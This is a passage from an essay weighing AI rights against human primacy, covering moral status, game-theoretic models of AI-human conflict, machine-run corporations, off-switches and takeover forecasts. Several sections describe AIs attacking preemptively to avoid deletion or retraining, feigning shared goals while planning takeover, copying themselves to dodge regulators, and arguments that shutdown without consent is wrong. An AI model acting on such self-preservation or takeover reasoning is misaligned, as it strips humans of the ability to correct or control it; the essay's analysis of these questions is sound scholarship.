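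A machine might also be conscious but lack the kind of consciousness that would justify giving it rights. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that a "natural person", a being that deserves rights for its own sake as humans do, must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and be able to feel strongly good and bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that it is even harder to find a person in AI systems as they increasingly run as swarms. If 1,000 copies of a model each answered one message and then stopped, it would be hard to say who held the rights.

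This seems a good reason not to give chatbots the vote, but it doesn't defeat the utilitarian argument. A moment of agony is bad even if the being that feels it stops existing a second later, and a utilitarian can add up a billion such moments without needing a person who lasts through them. The test might not exclude an emulation, which could have a single continuous stream of experience like the person it was copied from. Hoel and Aguirre don't rule out artificial consciousness, and in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) says it would be wrong to refuse a mind personhood merely because it runs on silicon.

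Other writers would put humans first even if AI were conscious. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) holds that a conscious AI would not automatically deserve the rights of a human or even an animal, and that people should be allowed to shut it down by default, as a matter of prudence about risks to humans. A utilitarian would ask why prudence shouldn't also cover the risk of killing something that matters morally.

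Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, considers machines that some reasonable people regard as persons and others don't. If society gives these machines full rights, it may sacrifice human lives for objects that feel nothing, but if it refuses, it may be permitting slavery and murder.

Hoel wants to avoid the dilemma by building "qualiaphobic" AI, which would be as unlike a conscious system as possible. One model for it is a lookup table, which finds each input in a list and returns the answer stored next to it. He argues that almost no credible theory would count a lookup table as conscious. If engineers could make capable AI similar enough to one, a law that favoured humans would wrong nobody. This plan couldn't cover emulations, because they are made to copy the structure of a conscious brain. A total utilitarian would also object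 that machines without feelings use resources that could support happy ones.

### Helping existing people or creating happy ones

That objection assumes it is good to create happy beings who would otherwise never exist, and many people disagree. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." On his view, a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child. By the same reasoning, a country that banned machine minds would not wrong the minds nobody built. Nicholas Agar, the philosopher who thought enhanced people might have a higher moral status, saw a reason not to create them, because they would have a stronger claim to scarce resources than ordinary people.

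Shulman and Bostrom think a strict version of this view has unacceptable results, such as giving people no moral reason to slow climate change for future generations. A milder version would give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Some philosophers also think people have a strong duty to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. These philosophers would have good reason to support limits on building machine minds until somebody knew how to make them happy.

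Narveson's slogan supports favouring humans over machine minds only until those minds exist. Suppose a laboratory breaks a ban and creates a million conscious minds. They are now among the existing beings we morally ought to make happy, and the fact that nobody should have made them doesn't excuse laws that neglect them. They might also gain more from extra resources than people could. For example, a machine might be able to buy a thousand extra years of thinking time, while even a rich person can't buy that much extra life. The slogan is therefore a much better defence of bans on building machine minds than of laws that disadvantage those that already exist.

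Someone who isn't sure whether creating happy beings is good could divide resources between the two views. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that she should set something aside for existing humans even if she thinks machines would probably make better use of it. But under some methods of handling moral uncertainty, she should give everything to the machines, because the possible benefit is so large.

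### Loyalty to one's own kind

In "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the demand for impartiality. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who took over running Earth and concluded that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought people could reasonably resist even if the aliens had counted everyone's interests correctly. He wrote that the only question left would be which side you were on. He thought people had to make moral judgements from a human point of view because they had no other, though he didn't think humans were important to the universe.

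Williams denied that this was like racism. Racists have usually felt the need to invent another justification, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people generally accept "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, replied that people also ask which side you are on in wars and ethnic conflicts, when they want loyalty to override justice. Williams is right that people treat being human as a reason, but most white South Africans once treated being white as a reason too, so wide acceptance of a reason doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

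Governments already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, and a law could favour humans on similar grounds. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that loyalty based on social ties might not always favour humans over machines. A woman might be much closer to an AI assistant that had worked with her for twenty years than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

Hendrycks favours a theory called Eigenism, which weights each being's well-being by how closely it is connected to you. *Eigenism* (2026) offers this as an answer to the utility monster, since a machine with little connection to you would have a small claim on you however happy it was. One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, objected that such a theory could excuse racism, and said that a table in the Eigenism paper gave the family dog about 75% as much weight as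 all strangers from different cultures combined.

If it is right for humans to favour other humans because they are human, powerful machines could claim the same right to favour machines. *Eigenism* proposes to avoid this by giving AIs such a deep shared history with people that losing humanity would mean losing part of themselves. If that worked, machines might be loyal to humans, but they would also have a stronger claim to belong to the community that human law protects.

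Even people who accept loyalty as a reason to favour their own usually put limits on it. A mother may buy her daughter piano lessons instead of giving the money to strangers, but she may not take a stranger's dinner. By the same reasoning, loyalty could justify reserving enough for humans to live very well. Keeping billions of conscious machines in poverty so that humans could have everything else would be much harder to justify that way.

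### Peaceful disempowerment and suffering

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's forecast of falling wages, thinks loyalty to the human species is the wrong starting point. Commenting on Beren Millidge's essay about capital ownership, he argued that peaceful human disempowerment wouldn't necessarily be bad. He compared humans to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept power for a few more decades by stopping the industrial revolution. Many did better individually by investing in industry, and they gradually came to care about people outside their class. Barnett thinks people could similarly prosper alongside machines, come to see sophisticated AIs as people, and perhaps become uploads themselves. They could then accept machine successors much as parents accept that their children will inherit the world.

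In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a forum post from 2025, Barnett distinguishes between protecting AIs and letting them run their own lives. Laws protect a child from abuse, but an adult also has the right to choose a job and spend her wages. So someone could support a ban on cruelty to machines and still want every machine kept under human control. Barnett wants people to consider giving AIs legal autonomy as well. He also thinks rights for machines could make humans safer, which is a separate question from whether machines deserve them.

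Barnett's case for giving up human rule assumes that people will survive and live well afterwards. A similar assumption would have been reasonable for the British peers, who lost their veto but kept their land, and badly wrong for the Russian aristocracy after 1917. Humans who had given up control could no longer insist that the rest of the transition be peaceful, so the case depends on how good the reasons are to trust the machines.

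Barnett has also argued that human control wouldn't produce a utilitarian paradise, because people mostly use their wealth to benefit themselves and their families. The essayist Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, worries that human control could lead to more of it. People already kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives. Tomasik fears that with advanced AI, people might spread wild animals to other planets or run detailed simulations full of creatures that suffer.

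Machines with no interest in human values might create fewer conscious beings, although they could also run suffering minds as workers or experimental subjects. Tomasik is unsure which future would contain more suffering. He also worries that an AI that almost shared human values might create huge numbers of conscious beings and treat them badly. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have less reason to create them.

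Tomasik's doubts undermine the assumption that keeping humans in charge is automatically the compassionate choice. But they don't show that machines would be kinder, and people have sometimes changed how they treated weaker beings after others persuaded them that it was wrong.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

With so much unknown, even a committed utilitarian has a good reason to keep laws that favour humans for now. People can repeal those laws if they turn out to be a mistake, but they may not be able to take back power they have handed to machines that turn out to feel nothing.

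Suppose handing over power today had an equal chance of leading to a wonderful future or a worthless one, and a century of research would raise the chance of success to 80%. A total utilitarian should wait unless the delay would reduce the future's value by more than three-eighths. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of losing humanity's long-term future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. By that estimate, a gain of thirty percentage points would easily justify waiting a century.

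Commenters on the forum made similar points in reply to Hendrycks. One noted that a utilitarian could want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no well-being or might suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted happy machines to inherit the universe should want researchers to learn how to control AI first.

The strongest objection to waiting is that machines might suffer in the meantime. If a billion conscious minds spent the century in misery, humanity's caution would have harmed them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AIs so that people could compensate them later for restrictions imposed for public safety. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), the lawyer Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon distinguish pausing a machine from destroying it. They argue that even if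 some future AIs had the fundamental rights of natural persons, American law could still allow people to suspend dangerous ones and store their state, though permanent deletion might be harder to justify.

Waiting could also become permanent if human rulers found new reasons to keep power each time the research improved. Some utilitarians call this "lock-in". According to Hendrycks's essay, one of them, Matthew Adelstein, would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. But somebody would have to judge whether the machines were wise or merely persuasive, and people can't yet do that reliably.

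The argument from uncertainty therefore supports laws that people can revise, such as a ban on machine voting that expires after twenty years unless legislators renew it. A constitutional rule that nobody could ever change would itself be an irreversible mistake.

### Would believing the laws unjust bring them down?

Slavery lasted for more than two centuries in what became the United States, though many people knew throughout that it was wrong. Factory farming continues although many people who eat the meat feel uneasy about it. An unjust law can last a long time if powerful people benefit from it and its victims can't fight back. Laws against machines might last for the same reasons, at least while the machines are weak.

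A just law could also fall because people wrongly believed it was unjust. *AI rights will divide us* predicts that some people will form strong emotional bonds with human-like AIs and push for rights, while others will find such rights too costly or dangerous. This could happen even if the AIs felt nothing. A commenter on *not understanding sentience is a significant x risk* worried that AIs might neglect humans to help other AIs they wrongly believed had feelings, and that very moral people might allow this or even join in. The post's author didn't expect the well-being of AIs and humans to conflict so directly.

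In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres warns that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade politicians to grant models moral standing, which would give people with power an "ethical" pretext for making human needs a lower priority. The state laws against AI personhood suggest that legislators haven't been persuaded so far.

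Hendrycks describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control. Some utilitarian employees of an AI company think this will deprive future machines of an enormous amount of well-being, so they release AIs that can take over. They wouldn't need to persuade legislators, and a few people with the right access might be enough, however popular the law was.

Hendrycks's evidence that such people exist is thin. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than humans, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and accepting an outcome is very different from committing a crime to bring it about. Still, a company could guard against this danger by making sure that no small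 group of employees can release a powerful model.

Machines' own beliefs may eventually matter more, especially if machines enforce the law. Suleyman thinks that training a system to believe it may be conscious and have rights could make it impossible to control. Hoel points out that an AI might see itself as a utility monster and conclude that it should favour AIs in every conflict, even if that meant killing all humans. He says this would be "an actual alignment success" if its makers had taught it to maximise well-being impartially.

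Such a machine would have a moral reason to overturn a law that reserved everything for humans. It would have much less reason to overturn one that reserved 0.01% for them, because that law would take almost nothing from other minds and breaking it might start a war. People who want the law to outlast their own power may therefore do better to ask for a share that machines could consider fair.

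## Would legal rights for machines protect humans or weaken them?

A machine that cared nothing about fairness might still obey the law if it had something to lose. Today's AI systems own nothing, and their makers can delete them at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that this arrangement would push capable machines towards war with humans. They think people would be safer if such machines could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. Their proposal relies on machines needing people, whereas Guive Assadi's similar proposal relies on machines needing each other.

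### Why each side would attack first

Suppose a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, and the company could replace it with one that shares 80%. The law lets the company delete the first AI, and the police would help if the AI resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act against the company first.

Salib and Goldstein count any human move that stops an AI from pursuing its goals as an "attack", including shutting it down or retraining it. An AI attacks by stopping humans from pursuing theirs. Each side expects retaliation if the other recovers, so each tries to make its victory permanent. The alternative is to ignore the other side. The payoffs are illustrative:

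| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, instead of the 6,000 they would have had if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

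Threats of punishment wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to fear. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. In one version, humans keep the AIs running but make them work almost entirely for human purposes. The AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so neither side gains by changing its behaviour. But if a one-sided attack gave the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from fighting, which would leave humans with at most 2,999. They would get more by leaving the AIs alone, but the AIs would then attack. AIs might also expect humans to break a promise that cost humans money every day.

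### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract can make both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a contract, whichever side performed second could cheat, so neither would want to go first. A contract would let the cheated side sue. Property rights would let the AI keep the computing time it had earned, and tort rights would let it sue anyone who deliberately damaged it or its property.

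Humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then another. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, which is more than a surprise attack would bring:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
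|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs keep trading | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer always the best choice, but it is still the best choice for anyone who expects the other side to attack. Let V be the total value of trade to an AI and q the chance that humans will keep trading. The AI should trade if

q × V > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q),

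which means that q must be more than 1,000 / (V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, the AI needs to be 99.9% sure of humans. If it expects 5,000 trades, worth 15,000, it needs to be only about 9% sure. Peace is therefore much safer when both sides expect a great deal of trade. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still easily exploit the machines, because giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate.

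In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total however long it has traded first, as if it lost everything it had earned. But a real machine could keep its earnings, trade until people had nothing left to offer, and then attack. Past trade wouldn't protect people, so they would need to remain useful.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. All these groups had lasting reasons to trade, which people and machines might not have.

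### What else would have to be true?

Salib and Goldstein don't recommend giving machines every human right, and they think even the basic ones would work only in certain circumstances:

- The machines must be moderately powerful. Humans can control weaker ones anyway, and machines that could win easily would have no need to bargain.
- Human work must stay valuable to machines. People could sell their land and computers only once, so trade in resources alone would eventually run out.
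- Neither side can know in advance which trade will be the last, since each would then want to attack before it.
- Machines should have no right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private.
- In return for their rights, machines could have duties not to buy weapons or political influence, and to tell regulators how they used their computing power.
- Penalties should reflect how much a violation helped a machine to become uncontrollable, even if nobody was hurt.

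These restrictions rule out much of what an ambitious company would want to do. Enforcing them also requires a regulator who can detect hidden copies and secret improvements, so the plan doesn't remove the need to police machines.

### When machines no longer need people

Even if machines did every job better, comparative advantage might still give them a reason to hire people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, which never run out. Steering a repair robot would take computing time away from finding primes, so the AI might pay a person to maintain its servers.

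Whether legal rights for machines would protect humans or weaken them depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a robot can do a day's repairs with 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and ten hours of chip time. A person needs no chips but uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heat and light. An AI short of chips would hire the person, but one short of energy would do the repairs itself and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark."

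They hope that powerful AIs would solve energy shortages, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. This might work for a while, but chip factories also need energy, land and materials. An AI that could build enough factories could turn the resources that support people into more chips, and its shortage of chips would give it another reason to take those resources.

Trade also has to be worth more than robbery. Let G be the value of future trade with humans, S the value of everything machines could seize, p their chance of winning and C the expected cost of fighting, including what they would lose in a defeat. Trade pays better if

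G > p × S − C.

Suppose trade with humans is worth $20 trillion to the machines, humans own $100 trillion, and the machines have an even chance of winning a war that would cost them $40 trillion. Attacking is worth $10 trillion on average, which is less than trade, so they should trade. If better weapons raised their chance of winning to 95% and cut the cost to $5 trillion, attacking would be worth $90 trillion. Humans would then be in danger even though their work was as useful as before.

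A peace deal might still be possible, but its terms would be much worse for humans. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than that. If machines instead had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1%, they could expect about 98% from fighting and would refuse any deal that left humans with more than about 2%.

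Humans could negotiate a better settlement with machines if war would destroy more resources. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. If such a system destroyed 30% of all resources in a war, machines with a 99% chance of winning could expect to gain only about 69% of the original total by fighting, so humans could demand up to about 31% in a settlement. But machines might disable the system before they attacked, or a false alarm might set it off.

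Salib and Goldstein concede that their plan could backfire. A moderately powerful AI could use its rights to get rich, use the money to become unbeatable, and then attack people who might have defeated it earlier. They think this is less likely than rights preventing a war, partly because they expect a war without rights, based on their first table. If people could reliably control the machines for another thirty years, or simply not build dangerous ones, granting rights early would be much riskier.

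### Companies that nobody can imprison

Hoel and Aguirre think almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Besides doubting machine consciousness, they argue from the legal status of companies, which have rights without being conscious. As early as about 1250, Pope Innocent IV wrote that a monastery could have rights as a fictional person, though not the same rights as a human being, since it had no soul.

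Some politicians want to let software run companies. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that a draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies, and that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of non-human corporation in June. Hoel and Aguirre call such businesses machine corporations, or "M-corps". The state bans on AI personhood wouldn't stop M-corps, because the bans don't apply to companies.

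The worst punishment an M-corp could face is a fine or dissolution. Suppose a fraud would earn $10 million, with a 10% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, so the fraud is still profitable on average. A human manager would also have to consider a 10% chance of prison.

Hoel and Aguirre describe thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves its money to sister companies and sets up new ones. Prosecutors might also have to look for evidence of intent in billions of pages of machine reasoning, some of it in a form people can't read.

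*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that although companies are legal persons, the law ultimately holds identifiable humans responsible for them, while an AI has no body or feelings that a punishment could affect. Salib and Goldstein would answer that a fine can deter anything that needs money to reach its goals. That seems right for a machine with one bank account and no way to move its money, but it is less convincing for one that can copy itself and let the guilty company go bankrupt.

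Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. A national registry would link each AI agent to a human supervisor, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and they suggest that stricter money-laundering rules could cut M-corps off from banks.

They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. An honest supervisor might also be unable to follow what her company was doing, like the benefits officer with 72 seconds for each file, though the threat of punishment might make her more careful.

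California already has a simpler rule. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. Courts don't have to decide who was in control, but the rule helps a victim only if there is a defendant who can pay.

### AI companies with human owners

In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel try another solution to the copying problem. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Other companies' AIs join in, and three months later the FBI arrives because somebody's AI has been using a defence contractor's network. Several AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

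Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its human owners would have to put their names on a public register. The A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat anything an AI did with that certificate as the company's own act, even if the AI was a rogue copy.

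The AI manager of an A-corp has reason to be careful about whom it trusts, since a disloyal copy with the certificate could spend the company's money. A-corps with careless managers would tend to go bankrupt. The survivors would behave more like single actors with consistent goals, which courts could deter with fines.

An M-corp and an A-corp could have the same software making the same decisions. An A-corp also has a known owner, but she might lack the real control over it that Hoel and Aguirre would require. She would normally be liable only for what she had invested. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage, its victims might recover only 1% of their losses, unless a court found a reason to make her pay more. Lawmakers could require A-corps to carry insurance, or make their owners fully liable.

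A more basic problem is that the deterrent depends on the AI having something to lose. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges in a footnote that an owner could take all the profits and close the company. An AI that expected this would have little reason to protect the company's money. The owner could instead pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. That would make fines more effective, but machines would gradually accumulate wealth for their own purposes.

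One reply to worries about disempowerment is that humans could still tax, vote and regulate. Taxing machines might discourage work less than taxing humans does, since machines may not value leisure, and governments could give the money to people who had lost their jobs or to everyone. Voters could also require companies to train their AIs in different ways, so that the machines didn't all have the same goals. This is a good answer as long as voters still control the government, which may depend on what machines can buy.

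### Can machines have property without votes?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. A machine might be allowed to own a factory but not to vote on the taxes it pays.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants are already in a similar position. They can't vote in federal elections, but American courts enforce their contracts. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because everyone would lose the benefits of doing business with them. Machines might therefore feel safe enough without the vote.

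The history of companies suggests that property rights can bring political influence without votes. In 1819 the US Supreme Court protected a college's charter as a contract that a state couldn't rewrite. In 2010 it ruled that companies could spend unlimited sums on political advertising. American companies still have no vote in national elections. But in the City of London, the capital's old financial district, businesses appoint many of the voters in local elections.

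*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights, which it says give capital too much influence over politics and law. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) notes that law develops by analogy, so corporate rights could become an argument for AI rights.

AI companies have already tried to use free speech rights in court. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes Character.AI's response to a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old user. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words, and that product liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025.

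Rich machines could easily afford political influence. The 2024 US federal elections cost about $16 billion. If machines earned $10 trillion a year, they could match that with 0.16% of their income. Salib and Goldstein's proposed duty not to buy political influence could stop them from donating openly, but it would be much harder to stop a machine-run company from warning a town that it would build its next power station elsewhere if taxes went up. Hoel expects AIs to campaign for personhood, and machines that were good at persuasion might not need to spend much.

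Legislators could probably reserve the vote for humans long after machines became rich, but they would have much more trouble stopping those machines from influencing voters. Property rights for machines might therefore make human primacy harder to keep, even while helping people survive and live well.

### Rights with an off-switch

Some advocates of AI rights want much more than property rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs without rights will have an incentive to pretend to share human goals while they "quietly plot the takeover". It proposes letting AIs modify themselves and protecting them from any interference they haven't agreed to. That protection would apparently make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI without its permission.

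Alexander and Simon's distinction between suspending an AI and deleting it offers a compromise. They expect American courts to weigh an AI's right to keep existing against people's right to protection from catastrophe. A mandatory off-switch would usually pass that test because it would only suspend the AI, which people could turn back on. Human law already makes a similar compromise when it lets a hospital detain someone who is an immediate danger to others but requires a court to review the decision.

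The AI would also be entitled to a fair procedure. Alexander and Simon propose a periodic or continuous safety review, perhaps by a trusted AI. Officials might need to suspend a system within seconds and let a court hear its case afterwards. Alexander and Simon call this a plan B, for use if a ban fails and such machines exist.

A reversible switch could also make the peace between humans and AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe more stable. In their tables, an AI gets nothing if humans attack it and it doesn't fight back. If humans could only suspend it, and the prospect of restarting was worth 2,000 to it, accepting suspension would be better than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. If trade was also worth more than 5,000, the AI would do better by cooperating whatever humans did.

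But the AI would have to believe that somebody would restart it. A suspended AI can't go to court, so a human or another machine would have to sue for it. Storing an old model costs very little, but running it takes up chips that a newer model could put to better use. A company might therefore keep its promise not to delete thousands of old models and never run any of them again. The switch would also have to reach every copy, including any that had escaped to another country.

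### When does trade stop paying?

Salib and Goldstein agree with pessimists that contract rights won't protect people from machines that gain nothing from trading with them, but the two sides disagree about when machines will reach that point. Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue long after machines become better than people at every useful task, and might make people immensely wealthy. If pessimists such as Moravec are right, machines will outbid people for energy and land instead of hiring them.

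Economists could test this in industries where machines already do every task better than people and AI-run companies can hire whomever they like. They would have to exclude jobs that the law reserves for humans and jobs that exist because human customers want a human. If Salib and Goldstein are right, these companies should keep paying people well as the machines improve, especially while chips are scarcer than energy. Pessimists would expect pay to fall below the cost of the energy and land the workers need to live.

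## How long could human primacy last?

If people stay useful to machines that have surpassed them, as Salib and Goldstein expect, a forecast of when machines will surpass people isn't a forecast of when people will lose control. Forecasters often merge three intervals:

- from now until machine minds surpass people at almost all mental work
- from then until people lose their influence over society
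- from then until people lose their welfare or their lives

Suppose machines surpass people in 2030, people lose their influence in 2060, and everyone lives comfortably until 2500. Human primacy would then last another 34 years, and machines would be able to do everything better than people for the last 30 of them. People could also lose influence before machines surpassed them, if officials handed most decisions to machines that were cheaper than people but not better.

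### When will machines surpass people?

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the nerve cells of the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got the power of about a million personal computers of the time. Computers were getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so a single personal computer would match the brain in about forty.

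He expected robots to go through four generations. From 2000 to 2010, they would have a reptile's brainpower and follow fixed programs. In the next decade they would learn from reward and punishment, as mammals do. In the 2020s they would rehearse tasks in simulation and copy what they saw people do, and in the 2030s they would reason like humans. By around 2040, he told Platt, robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. The forecast assumes that good enough software arrives soon after fast enough hardware.

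Surveys of experts have given similar dates. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040–2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, the latest large survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

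The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to take at face value. The review attributes it to the extra time companies would need to adopt the machines, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, which consist of tasks, so the answers depend heavily on wording. The answers also date from 2023, before most of the recent progress. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s.

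AI has improved steadily at ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge how well AI did thousands of text-based job tasks. Models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by late 2025, and the researchers found little evidence of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, though only to a minimally sufficient standard.

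Steady AI progress can still speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

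METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

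Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose computing power and better software each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If the total rises from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, tripling software progress takes nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three.

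Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. That is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work per calendar day. With the lower figure of 1.4, the same method gives only about three times as much work.

Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. Speaking for himself in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year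 at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

These forecasts rely heavily on a recent trend at one company, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers. The trend is good evidence that machines will soon surpass people at AI research, but weaker evidence about work such as diplomacy, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

### How long could people stay in charge afterwards?

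Moravec thought human voters would still be setting taxes on robot companies around 2050, about ten years after robots had surpassed people. He gave no date for when this would end.

Hanson expected the age of emulations to end when designed AI became as cheap to run as emulations, or when people learned to merge and divide minds. He wrote in 1994 that this age might last a long time, "at least subjectively to uploads". In *The Age of Em* he suggested it might last only a year or two of calendar time. If so, people who relied on a deal with emulations might have to negotiate again, with very different minds, before their next election.

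In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik argued for a gradual transition, or "soft takeoff", because AI has nearly always advanced in small steps and is held back by limited computing power. A single AI trying to overtake the world by improving itself would also have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. But Tomasik still expected that humans would eventually be unable to keep up and would have to pass power to faster uploads or trusted AIs. A soft takeoff would give them more time to choose these successors.

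Christiano (2014) once held a similar view. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, he predicted no sudden jumps, but thought human management would become implausible as machines multiplied. He imagined some of the world's seven billion people managing the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. Even if everyone helped, each person would have to supervise 1,000 workers, which allows two hours per worker in a 2,000-hour working year. With 70 trillion workers, that falls to 12 minutes.

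In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports his definition of a takeover: AI systems would "call the shots" as humans do today, and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He worries that developers who wanted to pause couldn't do so safely, because their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the system and continuing to develop it.

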